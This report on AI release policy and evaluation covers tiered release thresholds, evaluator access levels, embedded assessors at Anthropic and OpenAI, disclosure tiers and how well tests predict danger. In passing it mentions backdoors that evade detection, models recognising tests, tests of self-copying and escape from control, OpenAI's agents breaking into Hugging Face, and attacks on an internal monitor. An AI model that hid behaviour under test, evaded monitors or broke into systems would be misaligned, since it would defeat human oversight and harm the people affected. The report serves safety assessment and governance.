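Finch is L2 for cyberattack and L1 elsewhere. DeepSeek has to work out how close Finch's hacking ability comes to the red line, apply safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages and get the committee's approval. A staged release might start with a hosted service and a few security firms. This would give DeepSeek a chance to learn more about the model before releasing the weights, which it could not reverse.

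Kestrel's biology score of 76 is above the closed frontier, which makes it L3 in that area. It would look harmless on an overall ranking because its average is lower than that of the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek cannot publish the weights unless it documents a safety margin. It might still offer Kestrel through its website with biology filters, because the service gets its own assessment. Or it could remove some of the biological ability and test again. If the score fell to 58 and stayed there after further training, Kestrel would be L1.

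Judging each area separately is a strength of the policy, because a model that is bad at hacking could still help an attacker with a pathogen.

The weakness is at the bottom of the scale. Once DeepSeek publishes Finch, the strongest open-weight model scores 58 for cyberattack, so the next model to score 57 is L1 and needs no red-line analysis, even if 57 is dangerous. This is the moving-baseline problem again, and it also affects the top tier. If a closed developer released a model that scored 85 in biology, Kestrel would drop from L3 to L2 without changing, and DeepSeek would no longer have to document a margin.

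DeepSeek seems aware of this. When it estimates a risk, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the model's marginal contribution, and its cumulative contribution. The cumulative contribution should reveal small steps that add up to a large one. However, the tier still depends only on the comparison with other models, so a high cumulative figure would matter only if somebody at DeepSeek chose to act on it.

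#### Expert judgment without published numbers

DeepSeek says that the red lines rest mainly on the judgment of frontier safety experts and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy sets no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis of a top-tier model's safety margin.

Judgment is defensible here. Nobody has a reliable way to turn a test score into a probability of catastrophe, and a precise number could give false confidence. The trouble is that a margin means little to outsiders unless they know how large it is and what it has to cover. Suppose that the experts put the red line for biology at 20 percentage points of uplift and that Kestrel's measured uplift is 12 points. The margin is 8 points. If the testers missed 5 points through poor elicitation, and better tools add another 4 after release, the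 true figure becomes

12 + 5 + 4 = 21 points,

which is over the line. A margin of 10 would have been enough. DeepSeek could truthfully report a documented margin in either case, and the public would be unable to tell which one it had.

The policy also doesn't specify how the experts should settle a disagreement. If four members of the committee think Kestrel is safe and three do not, it is unclear whether a majority is enough. This matters especially because some members come from the teams that build and sell the models. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's rule that evaluators must be independent of release staff should help, but both groups still work for the same company.

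In each new model card, the document that accompanies a release, DeepSeek must confirm that the model went through the process, name the risk areas, summarise the results (including any outside evaluations) and give its reasons for release. This is considerably better than what most open-weight developers provide. The summary could also include the size of the margin without revealing test questions or anything else useful to an attacker.

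Testers may also need to do more than switch off the service's filters, because the model keeps its trained refusals unless they remove them. In its gpt-oss study, OpenAI also trained the model to be more dangerous, which is closer to what a serious attacker would do. If DeepSeek only switched off the filters when testing Kestrel, it might measure 12 points of uplift instead of the 17 it would measure with OpenAI's method.

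### Other proposals for tiered release

DeepSeek's tiers resemble a July 2025 proposal by Özcan and colleagues to replace the choice between open and closed models with a tiered approach. Developers would open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate its risks, and ideology, precedent and commercial pressure should not influence the decision.

DeepSeek has to show that an L3 model is safe enough to publish, much as Özcan and colleagues would want, but for an L1 model it mostly has to show that a more capable open model already exists. It would then be relying on a precedent that another company may have set carelessly. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Under DeepSeek's policy, such a release would raise the threshold for L2, so more of DeepSeek's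 own models would qualify as L1.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that safety institutes and outside specialists assess models and define the thresholds, and that governments enforce them. DeepSeek's staff assess the models and define the thresholds themselves, and no one enforces them. A company can put its own scheme into effect much faster. *Beyond the Binary* was published almost a year and a half before DeepSeek's policy, and no government has adopted anything like its proposal for open weights.

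Toh and Jain would be stricter with frontier systems. They divide AI systems into three tiers, for learning, for exploration, and for work at the frontier. Open weights suit the first tier, where developers have deliberately kept the models limited. In the second tier, whether open weights are suitable depends on the model, and users may have to register. Developers should not publish the weights of third-tier models. An independent body would place each system in the highest tier called for by any one of its features, such as its capability, autonomy, field of use, or purpose and safety record.

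Kestrel's biology score would probably put it in the third tier, and a documented margin would make no difference. This avoids arguments about whether 8 points is enough, but it would also rule out a release that might be safe. That may be justified for a model that nobody can withdraw, at least until developers can show that their margins hold after other people have spent a year or two altering the weights.

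## What outside evaluators are given and who sees their results

The independent body that Toh and Jain call for would have to test a model before placing it in a tier, so the developer would have to share the model with it first. Any rule that requires outside tests before release would also require this. Testers also need more access than the public will get, including versions without filters and enough requests to produce reliable statistics. If they can't start until launch, they may discover a danger only after the public already has the model.

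The EU Code of Practice tells signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers an answer by classifying access according to how much of the model evaluators can reach, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they have.

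### Model access, information and time

With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each piece of text, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all of the model's internal calculations. The developer can provide all three kinds of access through an API or on its own premises, so evaluators don't need a copy of the weights.

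Deeper access can matter a lot for rare behaviour. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but only if they know which answer to look for.

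It helps outside evaluators to know what was in the training data, which tools the released system will have, how the safeguards work, and how the developer's own tests went. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full transcripts would be much more useful, because a low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that somebody ran the test badly.

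Evaluators often have very little time. The UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of how more time can help. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought that attackers could not use them, but further analysis proved that they could.

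More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For instance, evaluators with little time for testing can get precise results from fewer samples if they can see output probabilities. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, is very hard to find from outside, even for someone who has read the whole training set.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three levels, each of which includes the access below it.

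| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without filters or trained refusals | Broad topics in the training data, how the safeguards perform, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | Backdoors, rare failures, and abilities that prompts alone don't draw out |
| AL2 | Further training, output probabilities, responses of the filters | Methods behind the internal tests, detailed settings | At least 20 business days | Underperformance visible only in the model's internals, and errors that only full test transcripts would reveal |
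| AL3 | White-box, with direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Anything the developer changes after the test, and whatever these newer methods can't yet detect |

The Code describes three standards that could count as appropriate: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They regard AL1 as the minimum for a frontier model under the Code, and by their reading a week of access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls well short of it. They also warn that meeting one of the first two standards does not guarantee compliance. The Code is loosely worded, so this is their interpretation, and they relied on public information about what companies provide.

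They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 might suit a large jump in capability when the release decision depends on the results. A binding outside check would matter most in that situation, yet as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Most of the evidence that white-box testing uncovers more comes from open models. AL2 seems a realistic demand, since companies had already provided most of its elements to somebody.

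### Agreements with government institutes

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. By September 2025, it had worked with CAISI for more than a year to test its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and they had recently begun testing the security of its products too. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released version.

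The UK Institute focused on safeguards against biological misuse. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that OpenAI gave the Institute unreleased versions of models with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met weekly. The Institute sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to retrain models and change how it enforced its policies. The repeated contact probably helped, because testers could check whether fixes worked.

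These agreements give the institutes some of the access in AL2. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let the institutes examine several versions of the companies' filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. But the agreements are voluntary, so a developer can offer less next time. The UK Institute has published its own results, including those for Mythos Preview, but it is unclear how much a developer can edit or delay what either institute publishes. Private evaluators had less freedom in mid-2025, when OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that they needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say over how its system cards described the evaluators' work.

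### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic let six METR employees work inside the company as embedded assessors. They have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture, after internal approval, when an assessment really needs it.

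METR can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them or require redactions outside narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

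Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, which suggests a lasting presence rather than a visit before each launch. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a release.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented them partly as a way to keep its promise of outside assessment under the White House Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* shows that the agreements differ considerably.

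| Assessor | Scope and duration | Terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
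| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, adds that the company can request delays to publication.

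Goodfire's work could be an early example of the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues found missing. But the work mainly helps OpenAI debug its training, so the public may not learn much from it.

The four agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

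Restricting assessors' conversations with employees is a serious limitation, because employees can tell them which records to ask for. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they would do little to determine whether a new model's biological capabilities make it too dangerous to release.

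More access would also take more time to use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. A few weeks can be enough for a narrower task. According to METR's *Updates*, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

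### Publishing results without helping attackers

Evaluators with full access still have to decide what to tell the public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on biology tests proposes three tiers of disclosure, based on discussions among the Forum's member companies and other experts.

| Who is told | What they are told |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, broad methods, models tested, safe examples of tasks, main findings and limitations |
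| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

The tier can change with the result. Under the Forum's proposal, a test that finds no dangerous ability might justify publishing more, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, its developer might publish only the overall level of risk. For example, readers might see most of the study if Heron had raised novices' success by 4 percentage points, but little more than a risk rating of "high" if the increase had been 20 points.

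This makes sense as a precaution against helping attackers, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the models that most need scrutiny. It's a particular problem if Heron's developer then says that its filters make the service safe, because readers can't check how dangerous the model is or whether the filters work. The middle tier also includes elicitation methods, which readers need to judge whether testers tried hard enough. Many of the experts wanted to publish these methods, but the Forum found no consensus. It suggests that a report could at least give the number of hours testers spent.

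Details of a vulnerability can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. This works for a hosted model but not for open weights, since people will still be using unpatched copies.

Some of the conflict between checking and secrecy is avoidable. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, covering what each test measures, how testers ran it and how the result affected decisions. Charnock and colleagues think such a template lets developers describe their tests much more thoroughly without publishing anything that poses a security risk. For example, a developer can explain how it recruited novices for a test and scored their work without naming a pathogen.

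The conflict is harder to avoid when the explanation itself is sensitive. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, separate from the work of its embedded team. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk were redacted.

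Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially valuable and would show others how to go faster. The second reason is a good one. But Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and outsiders can't determine whether it did without the evidence Anthropic has withheld.

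METR has handled smaller redactions well. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR gave a public opinion on each of Anthropic's five redactions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions unless the report indicated otherwise. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the missing passages matter, without the developer having to reveal anything secret.

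### Telling governments before and during training

Governments can receive details that are too dangerous to publish, but the details may arrive too late for them to act. Under the EU Code, for instance, the main report is due only when a model goes on the market, and by then the developer's staff may have used the model for months.

Officials who look only at released models can also misjudge the pace of progress. In the evidence on Anthropic, adding newer internal models raised the estimated rate of improvement modestly, from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. Nobody outside the company could have tested those models without an invitation.

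If developers gave notice before training, an institute would have time to recruit specialists and build tests. Belfield's proposed regulator would require this notice for large training runs. During training, the developer could share checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model. Suppose that halfway through training, Heron already raised novices' success by 9 percentage points, above the developer's limit of 5. The institute could then start testing the filters months before launch, and the government could ask companies that make synthetic DNA to tighten their checks on customers. Developers already share some checkpoints shortly before release, as OpenAI did with o3.

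A duty to report worrying results could discourage developers from looking for them. A government could reduce that risk by requiring reports on a fixed schedule, whatever the tests find. If a report leaked, it would also reveal the company's plans to its rivals. The Forum's tiers allow for telling government agencies about sensitive results but set no date for doing so.

### Leaks and conflicts of interest

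Developers have good reasons to worry about security. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see output probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's design, and that their records of successful attacks would help criminals. An evaluator who assesses several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas between them.

Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also take precautions, as METR (2026) does by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and using code names for unreleased models. Its team at Anthropic does not share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. These measures reduce the danger but do not eliminate it. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026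 and later probed its public systems, though the key was for public models and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

Independence may be harder to secure than confidentiality. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators. Under those conditions, frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.

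METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests that it values its independence, but it may still find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

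The letter's conditions would not prevent evaluator shopping, but METR's experience is mildly encouraging. In May 2026, METR published a review finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. A smaller organisation that depended on one developer's contract might find it much harder to publish such a review.

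## How well test results predict real danger

Even an independent evaluator with full access to a model can misjudge how dangerous it is, because a test can miss an ability the model has or reveal one that would be of little use to a real attacker. Anyone who uses test results to decide whether to release a model needs to know how often such results are wrong, and whether they tend to overstate or understate the danger.

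### Why tests understate or overstate danger

Weak elicitation can hide some of a model's abilities, so a team with less time to prepare its tests can give the same model a lower score. When the UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave one leading model for hacking tasks, the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model itself had not changed. With the better setup, the model could also reach a 25% success rate using about 13% of the text it had needed before.

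On software engineering tasks, the Institute found that the newest model with a basic setup usually did worse than the previous generation's model with the best setup anyone had built. Testing a model with a basic setup could therefore miss about a generation of progress, though this gap seemed to be narrowing in 2025. The Institute thinks its tests may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't train the models further.

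New tools and further training can also raise a model's ability after the test, which is why OpenAI tested retrained versions of gpt-oss.

Other errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, nobody was defending the network. Even if a real company had only a 5% chance of noticing each step, the whole attack would go unnoticed only about 19% of the time (0.95^32). However, a criminal can try many companies and needs only one that isn't paying attention, so the test's lack of defenders exaggerates the danger less for poorly defended companies than for well-defended ones.

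Tests of whether a model could escape human control have a similar problem. The Institute tested models on tasks they would need to complete to copy themselves across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing the identity checks for a financial account. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The Institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the tasks in sequence without anyone noticing.

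Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledged this problem with Mythos 5.2.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Poor elicitation could lower a hacking score by 10 points while the absence of defenders raises it by much more, and the developer would not know the size of either error.

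### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, models no longer score well below human experts, so developers can't take reassurance from that gap. On the UK AI Security Institute's questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that. By mid-2025, models also beat experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work.

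These scores cannot show whether a novice with a model would succeed in a laboratory. To test this directly, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in summer 2025, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

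Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave them an inventory that included materials they did not need. The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The main outcome was completion of the middle three, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

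Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the internet group's true rate was close to 6.6%, the true rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 17%.

The trial found no significant benefit, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer with Heron's limit of 5 percentage points could not have used this result to show that it met the limit, because the upper end of the interval is an increase of more than 10 points.

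The other results suggest that models helped a little. In the model group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group also did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, devised after seeing the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

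A model can beat experts on test questions and still help novices only modestly, partly because experts write the questions and so give the model a clear problem in the right technical terms. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. This mattered most in the DNA task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things.

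Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Suppose a task requires good instructions and a manual step that only 10% of novices can do, whatever they read. If a model raises the share of novices with good instructions from 40% to 80%, the overall success rate doubles from 4% to 8%, but a trial of this size would probably not detect the difference.

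Some participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph, for example, and the only training was a four-hour course. But heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so using the models more would not necessarily have helped. The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices in its internal studies who used a model more were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It has published too little about those studies to explain the difference.

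Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and later tools make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The trial is good evidence that a high score on biology questions does not by itself make a model dangerous in a novice's hands, but weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 is safe.

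### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2

A trial with novices is even less informative about CB-2, Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The danger is that a model could replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need to design and use such a weapon. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on experts who try the model on difficult scientific work.

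Anthropic's judgments have become less certain. In June 2026, it described its conclusion about Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated the CB-2 threshold by August. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had still not crossed CB-2.

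Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from two exercises in which participants used an AI model. In the first, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the second, on rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. But the model cited superficially relevant research and exaggerated the novelty of small changes to existing work. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

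The software used to run the model might also have contributed to those low scores. The teams had significant trouble with it, and an attacker with months to spare could fix such problems. An attacker who was already a good scientist could also make up for the model's poor judgment about which ideas were new.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides the improvement isn't enough to cross the threshold. Mowshowitz expects somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, causing a sudden jump in what they can do, and doubts these tests would reveal the jump in advance. This seems right, because the tests show how well today's experts do with today's methods, and a new method could remove several weaknesses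 at once.

An outside assessment of the previous model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, reached a similar view. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but noted that the company may have relied on fewer than ten experts, including only three on chemical weapons. With so few experts, replacing one or two might change the result. The review also estimated that in one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. It criticised Anthropic for disclosing no outside check of its biology and chemistry claims.

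Anthropic gave the version with looser biology safeguards only to vetted organisations, so it did not have to rely on this judgment alone. A mistake about the threshold would have been much more serious if Anthropic had published the weights.

### How much a pass should reassure

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers want to release 1,000 models and 300 of them are dangerous. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the others.

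| | Passes the test | Fails the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Not dangerous | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

60 ÷ 690 = 8.7%, or about 9%.

A model that fails the test has a 77% chance of being dangerous (240 ÷ 310), up from 30% before the test. That is enough to justify holding it back for more tests or stronger safeguards, even though 70 harmless models will be delayed too. Developers can correct those mistakes by releasing the harmless models later.

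Whether a 9% risk is acceptable depends on what the developer can do if the test was wrong. Suppose the host of a closed model takes two months to notice the danger and withdraw the model, while published weights remain useful to attackers for three years. Averaged over all models that pass, a hosted release leads to about 5 days of exposure to a dangerous model (8.7% of two months), compared with about three months for an open-weight release.

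The open-weight figure would fall to 5 days only if about 0.5% of the models that pass were dangerous. That would require a test that catches 99% of dangerous models and still clears 90% of the rest. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models developers' current tests catch, and the evidence on elicitation gives little reason to think it is that high. The risk also accumulates across releases. If developers published the weights of ten models that had passed, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one was dangerous.

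The comparison makes hosted services look safer than they are, because withdrawing a model after two months does not help if someone has already used it to make a pathogen, or if the host never notices the misuse. A 9% risk might be tolerable only if the service has filters and good monitoring.

The value of a pass also depends on how many models are dangerous to begin with. With the same test, the result would be:

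| Dangerous before testing | Dangerous among models that pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 60% | 25% |

As models become more capable, more of them are likely to be dangerous without safeguards. A test that was good enough for an earlier generation could therefore become inadequate even if its accuracy stayed the same.

### Safety margins and repeated tests

A safety margin makes the test harder to pass. Suppose that with a stricter pass mark, 95% of dangerous models fail but only 70% of harmless ones pass. Among the 1,000 models, 15 dangerous ones and 490 harmless ones would pass, so the chance that a passing model is dangerous would fall from 9% to 3%. The number of harmless models that fail would triple, from 70 to 210. The stricter mark may be worth using for open weights but not for a service that the developer can withdraw.

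Safety margins work best against errors that someone can estimate. If two weeks of better elicitation adds 10 points to a hacking score, a developer that tested in a hurry should leave a margin of at least 10 points. But a margin can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Even a cautious limit on biology question scores would not show whether novices can grow cells with a model's help, and most frontier models would probably exceed it anyway.

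A margin also fails if a model's ability jumps by more than the margin. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* suggests adding warning levels between Anthropic's two biology thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would partly answer Mowshowitz's question, because Anthropic would have to decide in advance which improvements mattered. The extra levels would not help if a model passed several at once.

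Repeating a test reduces errors that come from chance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes in the wording of a prompt can greatly change a score, so testers should try many versions. If the errors in two tests were completely independent, only 12 of the 300 dangerous models would pass both, along with 567 harmless ones. A model that passed both would then have about a 2% chance of being dangerous.

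In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If both teams use the same prompts and overlook the same technique, the second may miss many of the models the first missed. If it missed half of those 60, the risk would be 5%. If it missed all of them, the risk would be nearly 10%, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test would still reject some harmless models. A second team therefore helps most when it uses a different method, such as a laboratory trial when the first team used a set of questions.

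Trials are slow, however. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such expensive studies periodically instead of before every release, to measure the risk from AI models in general. Developers could then use the results to judge what scores on cheaper tests mean, though this becomes less reliable as new models differ more from those in the last trial.

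Testing again after release can catch dangers that appear only with new tools. If the weights are already public, the release can't be undone, but a worrying result can still give defenders warning and stop the developer from publishing a similar model.

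## What is gained by holding a model back

Defenders can learn from a later test that a released model is more dangerous than it seemed, but by then attackers may be using it too. Developers who hold a model back want defenders to use it first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The preparation window is the time available for this, from when a capability appears in a closed model to when it appears in an open-weight one. For cyberattack, testers have measured the window's length, and there is now some evidence about how defenders used it.

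### The lag measured in July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the Institute's first public estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models. The testers took two leading open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models with similar results. The lag is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the open-weight model that matched it.

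The main comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks needed only a technical background, while the hardest eight would normally require someone with more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

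American testers at CAISI reached a similar result. They found that GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability but closer overall to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore nearer to the frontier in hacking than in most other areas.

The lag was longer on the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan, which matters because a human attacker could take over the planning.

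Together these results give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would achieve little if the model kept stalling at the same step. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on narrow tasks that both always solved.

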